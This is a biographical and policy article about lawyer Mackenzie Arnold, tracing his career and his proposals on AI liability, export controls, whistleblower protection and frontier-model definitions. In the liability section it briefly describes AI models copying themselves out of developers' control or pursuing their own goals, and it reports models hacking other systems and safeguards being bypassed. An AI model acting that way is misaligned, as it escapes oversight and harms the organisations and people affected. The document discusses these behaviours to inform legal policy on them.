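# Mackenzie Arnold: legal training, career and work at the Institute for Law & AI

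## How did Mackenzie Arnold get from law school to AI policy?

Mackenzie Arnold is an American lawyer who works on how US law should deal with artificial intelligence. He is Managing Director of US Law & Policy at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), an independent think tank with hubs in Washington, DC, and Cambridge, England. His LawAI page lists his research fields as administrative law, agency decision making and liability. When he joined in 2022, the organisation was called the Legal Priorities Project (LPP), and AI was one of several subjects on its agenda, along with biological risks, climate change and the legal protection of future generations. He moved into AI policy mostly while working there, as the organisation dropped the other subjects.

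### Education and early posts

Arnold graduated summa cum laude from Boston College in 2017 with a bachelor's degree in political science. LawAI says he won two prizes there, the G.F. & J.W. Bemis Award for outstanding service to others and the Donald S. Carlisle Award for the top graduate in political science. Boston College's *School Notes* (2021) describes the Carlisle Award as the department's prize for the top graduating senior in its honors program. The college's *Awards and Fellowships* lists two winners for 2017, Arnold and Hagop Toghramadjian. It also lists Arnold among the political science students in Phi Beta Kappa, the American academic honor society.

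At that point he had won a Fulbright grant, which pays for a year of study, research or teaching abroad. According to Boston College's *Fulbrights and Fellowships 2017* (2017), he planned to work in Spain as an English teaching assistant, research special education in the region of Galicia and volunteer with an organisation for people with disabilities. He also hoped to arrange a videoconference between disability advocates in Spain and the United States. Afterwards he meant to go to law school and work in education and disability policy. None of these plans involved technology. LawAI says he completed the grant in Ourense, a city in Galicia.

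He then went to Harvard Law School, where he graduated cum laude. He studied there from 2018 to 2021, according to *Mackenzie Arnold*, his entry in The Org, an online directory of organisations and their staff. The entry is also the fullest list of his student and early jobs. It lists internships at the US Department of Justice and the New Jersey Attorney General's Office, and a job as a law clerk at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of the District of Columbia. (At an advocacy group, "law clerk" usually means a student or recent graduate who does research for the staff lawyers, rather than a judge's clerk.) It also lists a legal design internship and a design consultancy at Innovation Law Lab, a nonprofit that works on immigrants' rights, a teaching fellowship at Harvard University, and a legal fellowship at New York Lawyers for the Public Interest.

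There is some reason to doubt this list, since The Org gives no dates for any of the posts. Its entry agrees with what LawAI and Boston College publish where they overlap, which is on the degrees, the honors, the Fulbright and the court clerkship. LawAI also says he worked in public health law at a New York nonprofit, which it doesn't name, and The Org's listing of New York Lawyers for the Public Interest would fit. But directory entries often repeat a person's own résumé, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The Org is the only source for the name of that nonprofit and for the posts at the Justice Department, the New Jersey Attorney General's Office, the ACLU, Innovation Law Lab and Harvard. None of these posts would be surprising for a Harvard law student interested in public service.

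### The Legal Priorities Project

While Arnold was a student at Harvard Law School, other people there were setting up the organisation that would later hire him. The Legal Priorities Project (LPP, 2020) wrote on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, that the idea came out of the school's effective altruism group in the fall of 2018. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Arnold began his law degree that same fall, according to The Org, but neither LPP's launch post nor LawAI's later history names him as a founder. Christoph Winter, a legal scholar then at Harvard and the Mexican university ITAM, led the project. The other founding members were Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI, Eric Martínez of MIT and Jonas Schuett of Goethe University Frankfurt, who seems to be the Jonas Freund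 named in LawAI's current account.

Late 2019 is the best single date for the start of LawAI's work, although 2018 and 2020 are also given as founding years. The founders had the idea in 2018. LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* dates the project's launch to 2019, and the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) (2023), in its annual report for 2022, also puts its inception in late 2019. The EA Forum's reference entry, *Institute for Law and AI*, gives 2020, the year LPP introduced itself publicly, on August 30. By then it had raised two rounds of funding, registered as a nonprofit, held a seminar at Harvard Law School and organised a summer research fellowship.

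The founders wanted to create a field they called legal priorities research, which would first decide which problems legal scholars ought to work on and then do the legal research on those problems. To choose the problems, they relied on longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. At the launch, this led them to focus on advanced AI, synthetic biology, extreme climate change and the design of institutions. The research agenda that the Legal Priorities Project published in January 2021 kept three of these areas, replaced climate change with research on research priorities, and marked space governance and animal law for later.

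It was a small organisation with a few large donors. In 2022 it had the equivalent of 6.1 full-time staff and spent about $1.1 million. According to an earlier version of the EA Forum entry, its funding by July 2022 consisted of nearly $1.2 million from the Future Fund and much smaller sums from two other funders. The Future Fund was the grant-making arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November.

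### Arrival in 2022, and a clerkship

The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) hired Arnold in 2022 as Head of Strategy & Community Building, one of four hires listed in its annual report for that year. The month is less certain, but an account named only "Mackenzie" posted an LPP announcement on the EA Forum on June 7, 2022. The account is almost certainly his, since the annual report lists no other Mackenzie on the staff. That would put him at LPP within about a year of leaving law school.

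The announcement was for a writing competition on administrative law, which governs what government agencies may do, how they must do it and how courts review their decisions. Before a US agency issues a major regulation, it has to estimate the costs and benefits. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House, checks the estimate, and a document called Circular A-4 sets out how agencies should produce it. The Legal Priorities Project (2022) argued that the circular was an unusually good target because it shapes decisions across the whole government, it tends to survive changes of administration, and the Biden administration had just ordered work on modernising it.

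LPP thought the existing method undercounted catastrophes. Agencies discount future effects, so at a rate of 3% a year, a billion dollars of harm a century from now counts as roughly $52 million today. They also had little guidance on very unlikely but enormously destructive events, and the method had no worked-out position on how to value people who do not yet exist. Entrants had to write replacement text for the circular and an essay of up to 10,000 words defending it. LPP discouraged them from attacking the general discount rate because it thought others had already argued over it enough. The Future Fund paid for the prizes, which totaled up to $72,500, including $30,000 for the winner. Finalists could earn another $10,000 if the revised circular cited them or substantially adopted their wording.

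Six papers won prizes. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former LPP summer fellow, took first place with a paper on catastrophic risk and agency analysis. In its list of "issues and mistakes" for the year, LPP noted that the results might fall short of expectations because of problems with timing and coordination. The announcement uses "we" throughout, so it is impossible to tell how much of the reasoning was Arnold's, but it does match two of the research fields that LawAI now lists for him, administrative law and agency decision making.

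The other half of his title, community building, referred to what LPP also called field building, which meant using events and fellowships to interest law students and academics in its subjects. The largest such event of 2022 was a one-week summer institute in Oxford, which had 473 applicants for 35 places. LPP did not say who ran the institute. After September, LPP paused most of its field building because it lacked staff.

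When the annual report came out in May 2023, LPP described Arnold as "currently on leave completing a judicial clerkship". LawAI says he clerked for Judge Joseph A. Greenaway, Jr., of the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, which hears appeals from the federal trial courts of Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. Federal appeals courts sit one level below the Supreme Court. Panels, normally of three judges, decide whether a trial court or government agency got the law right, without witnesses or juries. Each judge employs a few clerks, typically recent graduates with strong records who stay for about a year. A clerk reads the parties' briefs and the case record, researches the disputed points and writes a memo to prepare the judge for argument. After the panel votes, the clerk often helps draft the opinion. Only the judge signs it, so there is almost no public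 record of a clerk's work.

LawAI's page says Arnold clerked "prior to joining LawAI". This is hard to reconcile with the annual report unless LawAI is counted from its change of name, or his joining from the end of his leave. The report is better evidence because LPP wrote it during the clerkship, but it does not help date his New York health law post. LawAI also places that post before he joined, but neither LawAI nor The Org gives dates for it, so it is unknown whether it came before or after the clerkship.

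### From legal priorities to AI

While Arnold was on leave, the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) was shifting its focus to AI, a change that had begun in 2022. LPP explained in its annual report that its staff now expected transformative AI much sooner than before. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made lawmakers and legal academics take the subject seriously, but LPP worried that they would respond to AI's power and neglect the problem of keeping it under control. Researchers were also starting to agree on which measures would help, such as safety evaluations and controls on computing power, which gave lawyers concrete proposals to work on.

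Two further reasons had less to do with AI. After the FTX collapse, policymakers and legal academics had grown wary of anything presented as longtermist. LPP also believed it had already made much of the case for legal protection of future generations, so further work there would have diminishing returns. LawAI leaves out both reasons in the shorter history it now gives. There it says that, after looking at problems from pandemic preparedness to institutional design, it became convinced that AI was the most important legal challenge of the time and saw little rigorous legal research on it. That is compatible with the 2023 account, which is more informative about the pressures on a small organisation that had lost its biggest known funder.

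LPP's new focus on US law mattered as much for Arnold as its new focus on AI. LPP reasoned that if transformative AI came soon, an American company would probably build it, so it moved the centre of its research towards US law. It wanted reports and primers that decision-makers could use quickly rather than slow academic articles, and it hoped to hire a senior researcher with a background in US law to work on AI risk. Arnold was not hired for that role, but he was an American lawyer already employed by LPP and interested in how federal agencies make decisions. LPP had made this shift by the time he returned from a federal appeals court.

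The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) was working on AI before it changed its name. In 2023 it was already advertising its summer fellowship as one "in Law & AI", and that November Arnold gave the US Senate a written statement on liability for AI harm on LPP's behalf. On November 28, 2023, an LPP researcher posting on the EA Forum still linked to the old website for new reports on AI governance. On February 7, 2024, the organisation used the forum to invite applications for "LawAI's" summer fellowship, so the new name became public in the ten weeks between those posts. The Org lists Arnold at LPP under the shorter title Head of Strategy; his later titles all concern US policy.

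### The legal terms his work relies on

Apart from administrative law, which came up earlier with the writing competition, most of the terms belong to the law of liability. Tort liability is the duty under civil law to pay for harm wrongfully caused to someone else. In the United States, tort law is mainly state law, and judges have developed much of it case by case.

Suppose one company (the developer) trains an AI model, another (the deployer) builds it into a product, and the product injures a stranger. If the stranger sues the developer for negligence, he has to show that the developer owed him a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the injury, and that he suffered damage the law recognises. The second is often the hardest to show with a new technology, because someone has to establish what reasonable care would have been, and the developer holds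 most of the records. Under strict liability, the stranger still has to prove causation, but the developer must pay for the harm it caused however careful it was, as people who blast with explosives generally must already.

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can write into a statute that it overrides state rules. Courts may also find that a statute does so by implication, for instance where nobody could obey both the federal and state laws. Since tort law is mostly state law, a federal AI statute with a broad preemption clause could eliminate claims like the stranger's without mentioning negligence.

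A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term is awkward to use in law because the standard changes as the technology advances. Legislators tend to set the threshold using a proxy, such as the amount of computing power used in training, but the proxy becomes outdated.

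## What did he tell the US Senate about liability for AI harm?

Arnold told the Senate that existing law would often let the largest AI developers avoid paying for harm their models help to cause, and he recommended twelve changes. He spoke as LPP's Head of Strategy on November 8, 2023, at the AI Insight Forum on Privacy and Liability, one of a series of private meetings between invited experts and senators of both parties. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate Majority Leader, convened the forum. Because the meeting was private, the best record of Arnold's argument is his written *Statement to the U.S. Senate* (2023), which lists him as the only author and thanks Suzanne Van Arsdale for help. LPP adopted the recommendations in a summary it added to the online copy, Arnold's *AI Insight Forum* (2023).

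Arnold expected liability law to work well for some AI harms, compensating victims and pushing companies towards safer products. But courts can rule only on the cases in front of them, so he thought they would be slow to settle the questions AI raises. He picked out four problems for Congress.

### Misuse and stolen models

The first problem was deliberate misuse. The threat of a lawsuit does little to deter people who already know they are breaking the law, and a small criminal group can't compensate many victims. The developer has more money and more control over who gets hold of the model, but it may escape liability because a court could treat the criminal's act as an intervening cause, an event between the defendant's conduct and the harm that breaks the chain of causation. Arnold also thought the law was unclear about what companies had to do to secure their models.

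He wanted strict liability for the worst cases (recommendation 1.1). Developers and some deployers would pay for harm from attacks on critical infrastructure and from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, however careful they had been. His precedent was the strict liability Congress had created for releasing hazardous chemicals into the environment. He also wanted developers to have a duty to test for capabilities that criminals could misuse, and to build in safeguards that users cannot easily remove (1.3). Developers are in the best position to find such dangers before anyone gets hurt, and a government agency could update the duties over time.

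He was more tentative about model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model, strip out its safeguards and train it further, and the developer can't take them back. Meta's LLaMA model had leaked a week after Meta announced it. In Recommendation 1.2, he asked Congress to consider either making developers strictly liable when criminals misuse stolen or openly published weights, or creating a duty to keep weights secure.

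Arnold admitted that this would be hard to get right. Open publication is a major source of innovation, and thieves sometimes get past even very careful security. A rule that covered only theft could also backfire, since a company could avoid it by publishing the weights itself. He suggested limiting the liability to the largest developers, which would exempt smaller open-source projects, or letting companies apply for a safe harbor, a legal shield for firms that meet set conditions. At the very least, he wanted Congress to require adequate security from the leading developers. Congress could also support open-source work through secure, subsidised computing platforms.

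### Harm that nobody predicted

A victim who sues for negligence generally has to show that the harm was foreseeable. Models often turn out to have abilities that their developers did not predict, so Arnold worried that courts would find the resulting harm unforeseeable and leave victims without compensation.

He first answered that the timing of each duty should depend on how easily the harm could be repaired (2.1). Developers should have to check before release for failures that could disrupt the financial system, but quick detection and repair may be enough for harms that are easy to contain. He also wanted a duty to test frontier models for unexpected capabilities, including signs that a model could act on its own (2.2). Testing would miss some of these, so developers would also have to monitor their models after release, report harm, and fix or withdraw any model that remained dangerous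 (2.3). He thought uncertainty about these duties put careful companies at a competitive disadvantage.

In recommendation 2.4, he proposed strict liability for harm that results when a model acts without human oversight, for example by copying itself out of the developer's control, altering itself or pursuing goals of its own. He wrote that "the model did it" is an untenable defense. Where a legal rule requires intent, which a court can't easily find in software, he wanted the law to hold a responsible person or company liable. His proposal was a precaution in 2023, because he did not think existing systems behaved in these ways. By the fall of 2026, AI companies had disclosed several cases of their models hacking other organisations' systems, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

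### Who pays, and in which court

A model usually passes through several companies before it reaches the public. Victims tend to sue the last one, which is often small and could have done little to prevent the harm. The third group of recommendations was meant to shift the cost to the companies that handled the model earlier.

Under joint and several liability (3.1), a victim can collect the full amount from any responsible party, which can then pursue the others for their shares. Arnold favored it because victims rarely know which company was at fault, while large companies can sort that out among themselves. He also expected a few developers to have such desirable models that they could force small customers to indemnify them, meaning to cover their losses. He wanted Congress to limit these indemnification clauses but still let developers indemnify their users (3.2). LPP's summary asked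 Congress only to "consider some limitations".

He also asked Congress to declare that AI systems are products (3.3). Courts had not settled whether products liability, the branch of tort law that covers defective goods, applies to AI. In products liability cases, courts focus on how safe a product could feasibly have been, and any company in the supply chain can be held liable. He conceded that this approach works poorly for defects that appear only after release.

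The fourth problem was federal law, because if Congress regulated AI, defendants would probably argue that the new statute preempted state tort claims. Arnold recommended a savings clause (4.1), which states that a federal statute leaves existing state remedies in place. He wanted federal rules to set duties in advance, and state tort law to compensate victims and adjust the standard of care as AI changed. He also wanted Congress to make clear that Section 230 does not cover generative AI (4.2). Section 230, enacted in 1996, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, but in his view a chatbot creates its own content.

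### An invented example

Suppose a wealthy developer supplies a model to a small deployer with $5 million. Under their contract, the deployer must reimburse the developer for any claim connected with the service, even if the developer was careless. An attacker breaks in through the deployer's account, copies the model from the developer's servers and uses it to do $100 million of damage to a chain of shops. The attacker has $1 million. A jury would put 70% of the fault on the attacker, 28% on the developer and 2% on the deployer.

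Under existing law, the result depends heavily on the court. If the court treats the attack as an intervening cause, both companies escape liability. If it finds them negligent, many states would make each defendant pay only its own share of the damages. The developer would then owe $28 million and could use the contract to take the deployer's last $3 million.

Under the strict liability version of recommendation 1.2, the shops would not have to prove that the developer was careless. Under 3.1, they could collect the whole $100 million from the developer, which could then recover $1 million from the attacker and $2 million from the deployer, assuming the law left the attacker's unpaid share with the developer. Under 3.2, the developer could not use the contract to recover more.

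| Who bears the loss (in $ millions) | Existing law, intervening cause | Existing law, both firms negligent | Recommendations 1.2, 3.1 and 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deployer | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Developer | 0 | 25 | 97 |
| Shops | 99 | 69 | 0 |

Most of the difference comes from the first two changes. The limit on indemnification saves the deployer $3 million but doesn't help the shops. Joint and several liability could also hurt the kind of small company Arnold wanted to protect. If the developer went bankrupt, the shops could collect all $5 million from a deployer that was 2% at fault.

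### Insurance and safe harbors

Arnold returned to liability in April 2025, in comments on a California working group's draft report on frontier AI. He wrote them with Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who favors strict liability for advanced AI, and both wrote in their own names, not for LawAI. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, objected first to the draft's suggestion that insurance could make companies bear the costs they impose on others. A company buys liability insurance because it expects to lose lawsuits, so a company that can't lose them has nothing to insure. A state could make insurance compulsory, but premiums would then reflect the few claims that succeed rather than the actual danger.

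They argued that liability suits a technology whose risks people still dispute. A regulator has to decide in advance which precautions are worth their cost, and needs political agreement that the danger is real. Under liability, companies choose their own precautions, and courts make the main decisions later, when they can see what happened. A company that believes a risk is imaginary should also expect to pay no damages for it.

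They compared this to a carbon price, which charges polluters for the damage they do. Nobody can measure AI risk well enough to tax it beforehand, but they expected victims could usually trace harm to a particular system afterwards. That seems optimistic for stolen or openly published models, because an attacker can run them on private computers and leave little evidence.

The two worried about safe harbors for the same reason. Some commentators wanted to shield developers from tort claims in return for publishing safety information or passing outside evaluations. Weil and Arnold replied that nobody yet knew how large the risks were or which precautions worked, and that a shielded company would have much less reason to take any precaution the law did not list. Negligence law already lets a company point to good practice as evidence of reasonable care, which they thought was enough. California's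 SB 813, for example, would have shielded developers that complied with third-party standards, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025). Two months after the comments, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a federal bill to protect developers from some civil suits if they disclosed their models' design specifications, PYMNTS reported in *Senate Bill Would Shield AI Developers From Civil Liability* (2025).

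Arnold had suggested a safe harbor in 2023, but as an exception to a new strict liability rule. The two positions are compatible if ordinary negligence would still have applied, which he did not specify. His emphasis did change on contracts. In 2023 he wanted to limit indemnification, whereas he and Weil later favored giving developers, deployers and users "wide latitude" to divide liability among themselves, except for harm to third parties, who have no contract to negotiate.

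### Negligence, contracts and certification

Strict liability is the most contested part of Arnold's proposals. In the 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Yale law professor Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule for developers, with some reforms. His central argument is that a developer captures only part of the good its model does, but strict liability would charge it for all the harm. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. If the developer had to pay for the theft, it would have a reason to make the model a worse teacher. Weil has suggested subsidising useful AI to offset this, but Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would leave the developer with the same reason to block a particular answer.

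Arnold proposed strict liability only in some cases, and none of his strict liability rules would apply if the beginner had used an ordinary commercial chatbot. But Ramakrishnan also rejects a narrower rule for models with abnormally dangerous capabilities. If the ability to attack infrastructure autonomously counts, he asks, what about the ability to find flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code? Recommendation 1.1 mostly avoids that problem because a court would ask what kind of harm occurred, not how dangerous the model's abilities were. Weil and Arnold added in 2025 that excessive litigation is least worrying where the trigger for liability is clear and rare.

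The argument about benefits is harder to answer. A model that can find flaws in a power grid's software can also help the people defending the grid, and releasing it might prevent more attacks than it enables. Under 1.1, the developer would pay for the attacks the model enabled, with no reduction for those it prevented.

In the invented example, the choice between negligence and strict liability matters most if the developer's security was reasonable. A careless developer can be held liable under negligence law, which Ramakrishnan says should cover failure to secure a model against theft. But if the developer was careful, negligence leaves the shops with little more than the attacker's $1 million, while strict liability still compensates them in full. The loss then falls on either the shops or the developer, though neither did anything wrong, and Arnold would rather it fell on the developer.

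Arnold and Ramakrishnan agree in some respects. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from a model's plainly bad behavior, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, without further proof. He also warns that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and concludes that AI urgently needs regulation that applies before harm occurs. Arnold's proposed duties to test, monitor and report would be such regulation.

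Dean Ball, a policy researcher, would move much of this out of tort law. In *How Should AI Liability Work?*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he warns that judges could extend strict liability to AI without a vote by any legislature. As an alternative, he imagines AI systems negotiating a contract for each commercial use. A florist might get generous cover from the developer and a hospital much less. Participating developers would get protection against tort claims. Ball says such contracts could provide for injured bystanders. A reader replied under the essay that bystanders have no contract with the developer, and that what they would accept depends on who would have to pay if there were no contract. Weil and Arnold made their exception for third parties on similar grounds.

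Ball accepts that contracts alone probably would not cover catastrophes, but he doubts that liability would help much either, because managers tend to ignore such extreme costs. This is a serious problem for Arnold, who wanted strict liability for exactly these cases. A company can't pay more than it is worth, so past that point a bigger disaster costs it nothing extra. The testing and security duties Arnold proposed help because they apply before a disaster happens.

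Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes instead that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would get protection from tort claims over misuse by their users. This would require more of companies than the safe harbors that most worried Weil and Arnold, but the certifiers would still have to know which precautions work. Ball would address this by letting several certifiers compete and try different standards. That might produce better standards over time, but anyone injured in the meantime by a certified developer's user might be able to sue only that user.

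AI Frontiers published a more general objection, that tort law is premature as the main way to regulate AI because judges lack technical expertise and norms are still forming. Weil and Arnold drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty.

### What Congress has done since

Congress had adopted none of the twelve recommendations by early December 2026, though several bills resemble them. The closest is the AI LEAD Act, from the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley. The Senate Judiciary Committee says it would classify AI systems as products. According to the committee's section-by-section summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, courts could hold a developer and a deployer jointly and severally liable if both contributed to the harm. The bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability,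 and keep stronger state protections. It would be easier on small deployers than recommendation 3.1 might be, because a court would dismiss a deployer that was not otherwise liable if the developer was solvent and in court.

The hacking incidents of 2026 led to more proposals. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, as Graham reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Hawley planned to hold companies liable for reckless design, according to Roll Call. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence and much harder than strict liability. At Hawley's hearing on September 30, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. A week later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft that would make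 it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), an earlier House draft would require large developers to report safety incidents and submit to outside audits. These requirements are close to recommendation 2.3.

Arnold wanted a savings clause because a federal statute that overrides state AI laws could also end ordinary tort claims, depending on its wording. A Senate draft from March 2026 included a general savings clause, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). By September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).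 In December, Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) still described a federal standard as something the midterm elections could bring. California has already stopped defendants from escaping civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, as Ramakrishnan notes.

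## What else has he published, and with whom?

Apart from the Senate statement and its summary, Arnold's known publications on AI are co-written, mostly with LawAI colleagues, and most list someone else as first author. They are about the government's existing powers over frontier models, how officials find out about dangers, and which models a law should cover.

### What the government can do without a new law

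In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, published in July 2024, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) asked whether the US government could use existing laws to set up a full licensing system for frontier AI. The government would track and license both the chips used for frontier AI and the creation of new models, and would also license the models' release. Their short answer was no. Such a system would need an act of Congress, and they thought presidents should rarely create one alone. But they saw value in working out which parts of it existing laws could support.

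Arnold is the third of the memo's five authors, after Charlie Bullock and Suzanne Van Arsdale. The memo describes one legal opinion as "this author's", so one person may have drafted that part, but it's impossible to tell how much of the memo Arnold wrote.

The memo ranks the laws by how useful they would be. It rates the Defense Production Act, the Export Administration Regulations, the president's emergency powers over foreign transactions, conditions on federal grants and contracts, and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers as the most promising. It ranks reviews of foreign investment, the Atomic Energy Act, and the laws against biological and chemical weapons lower.

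Bullock and colleagues deliberately included long shots, such as copyright. If OpenAI lost the lawsuits over its training data, it could in theory owe up to $150,000 for each of more than 100,000 works, or over $15 billion. A court might also forbid it to train on copyrighted text. Congress would then probably have to intervene, and could add a licensing requirement when it did. They estimated how likely the government was to use each law, but not whether that use would survive in court, because they thought that depended too much on the details.

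Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to let the president direct private industry for national defense, and has since broadened the definition of that term several times. Section 705 lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden apparently relied on it in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which told the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful AI models report on their training, security and safety test results. Title I lets the president decide who gets scarce materials. In theory, Commerce could use it to reserve AI chips for companies that met its safety conditions, which would work much like a license.

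Bullock and colleagues doubted that any president would go that far. No administration had used the allocation power since the Cold War, and during the COVID-19 pandemic officials used Title I to increase production of masks and ventilators, never to restrain an industry. Biden's use of section 705 was also unusual, because his order required reports indefinitely, while the government had mostly used the section for one-off surveys. They thought the public arguments against the order were weak, but conceded that it raised troubling questions about executive overreach. President Trump later rescinded the order.

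### Export controls, and the restrictions of June 2026

Under the Export Administration Regulations, companies need a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to export certain goods, software and technology. "Export" can include showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States. BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately, without the usual public consultation. It sent one to Nvidia in August 2022 about chips for China and Russia.

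Bullock and colleagues thought BIS could in theory restrict AI models in the same way, and that export controls would likely soon be used in new ways to oversee AI. They acknowledged that the regulations have a large gap because they generally exempt anything already published, including open-source software. Closing it could violate the First Amendment, since courts in the 1990s struck down export rules against publishing encryption software. They suggested that model weights might be easier to restrict than source code because humans can't read them.

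The prediction came true within two years. On June 12, 2026, Commerce sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use the company's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter reportedly followed another company's warning that researchers had found a way past the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from the rest at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to take steps against misuse of Fable's cyber capabilities, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls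 on key Anthropic models* (2026).

Commerce cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule in the Export Administration Regulations on exports that might help foreign military intelligence. Two years earlier, the memo had identified the regulations and the kind of letter Commerce would use.

The memo did not anticipate the legal theory as closely. Its discussion of export controls mostly concerned stopping the release of models or their weights. On access, it mentioned an argument that providing a model could count as unlawful "support" for a prohibited use. Commerce instead treated a foreigner's use of the model over the internet as an export. That reading was strained, because BIS had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House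 had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked the power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the military intelligence rule applies to a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, while the letter covered all foreign nationals. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

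The day after the letter, Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, linked to the memo as evidence that "some AI scholars" had seen this use of export controls coming, although the public and the AI companies had not. Frazier had a prior connection to one of the memo's authors, though, having written the 2023 primer *Defining "Frontier AI"* with Van Arsdale. There is no sign that Commerce used the memo.

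### Whistleblowers who report lawful dangers

After vetoing SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI safety, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on what to do instead. The group published a draft report in March 2025, and in April Arnold and three co-authors responded with three sets of comments, collected in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (2025). One set is the liability comments Arnold wrote with Weil. Despite the title, all three sets give the authors' own views, not LawAI's.

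Bullock and Arnold (2025) wrote the comments on whistleblowers. They objected to a passage that seemed to protect employees who reported lawful but dangerous conduct only if the company had broken its own policies. Such a rule would reward companies for having weak policies, since a company with no policies could not break them. They preferred the test in federal whistleblower law, which protects federal employees who reasonably believe there is a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

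They also pointed out that California already protected employees who reported violations of the law, so a new statute would be largely redundant unless it went further. They wanted a secure government hotline or office for AI reports. Without one, officials might not know who should handle a warning or how to pass it on safely, and companies would have more reason to worry about their trade secrets.

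The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), adopted little of this. It still refers to conduct that violates company policies, although it also suggests protecting reports about "a broader range of activities". Its whistleblower section doesn't discuss the existing California statute or recommend a hotline.

The law California passed three months later is closer to what Bullock and Arnold wanted. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, even if the company has broken no law. The employee can use an existing state hotline. But the danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1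 billion of damage. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the company's servers and discovers such a danger would probably have to rely on the older statute, which requires a suspected violation of law.

The legislature probably didn't get the idea from the comments, since Bullock and Arnold cited SB 53, then still a bill, as an example of the kind of protection they had in mind.

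### Which models should a law cover?

Arnold had worked on this question before. LawAI lists five authors for *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (2024), with Bullock again first and Arnold third. Lawmakers often set the threshold for frontier models in training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, because it is easy to measure and a developer can estimate it before training starts. But compute only roughly indicates what a model can do, which only roughly indicates how dangerous it is.

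The paper compares five definitions, including two from successive versions of SB 1047. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much computing in 2024. The final version dropped the performance test, which would have covered efficient models that used less computing. It covered only models that passed the compute threshold and cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have excluded models that used a lot of computing but had become cheap to train.

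In their comments on the California draft, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) recommended using compute as a first filter and then testing the capabilities of the models that pass it. Capability tests track danger more closely than compute does, but they are harder to define and carry out. Most of all, they wanted lawmakers to plan for updating the definition, which they called "perhaps the most important element" of an AI policy.

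Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After three years, a developer that uses 5 × 10^25 operations is exempt, even though its model is as capable as one that would have taken 1.35 × 10^27 operations when the law passed, more than thirteen times the limit. The law can also cover too much. If the biggest developers are by then using 10^28 operations, a model trained with 2 × 10^26, a fiftieth as many, may be well behind theirs but is still covered.

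*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) describes one alternative, tying the threshold to the largest model trained so far, for instance by covering every model within a factor of ten of it. In the example, the threshold would rise to 10^27. That would exempt the model that had fallen behind, but also more of the efficient ones, so it can't replace a test of capabilities.

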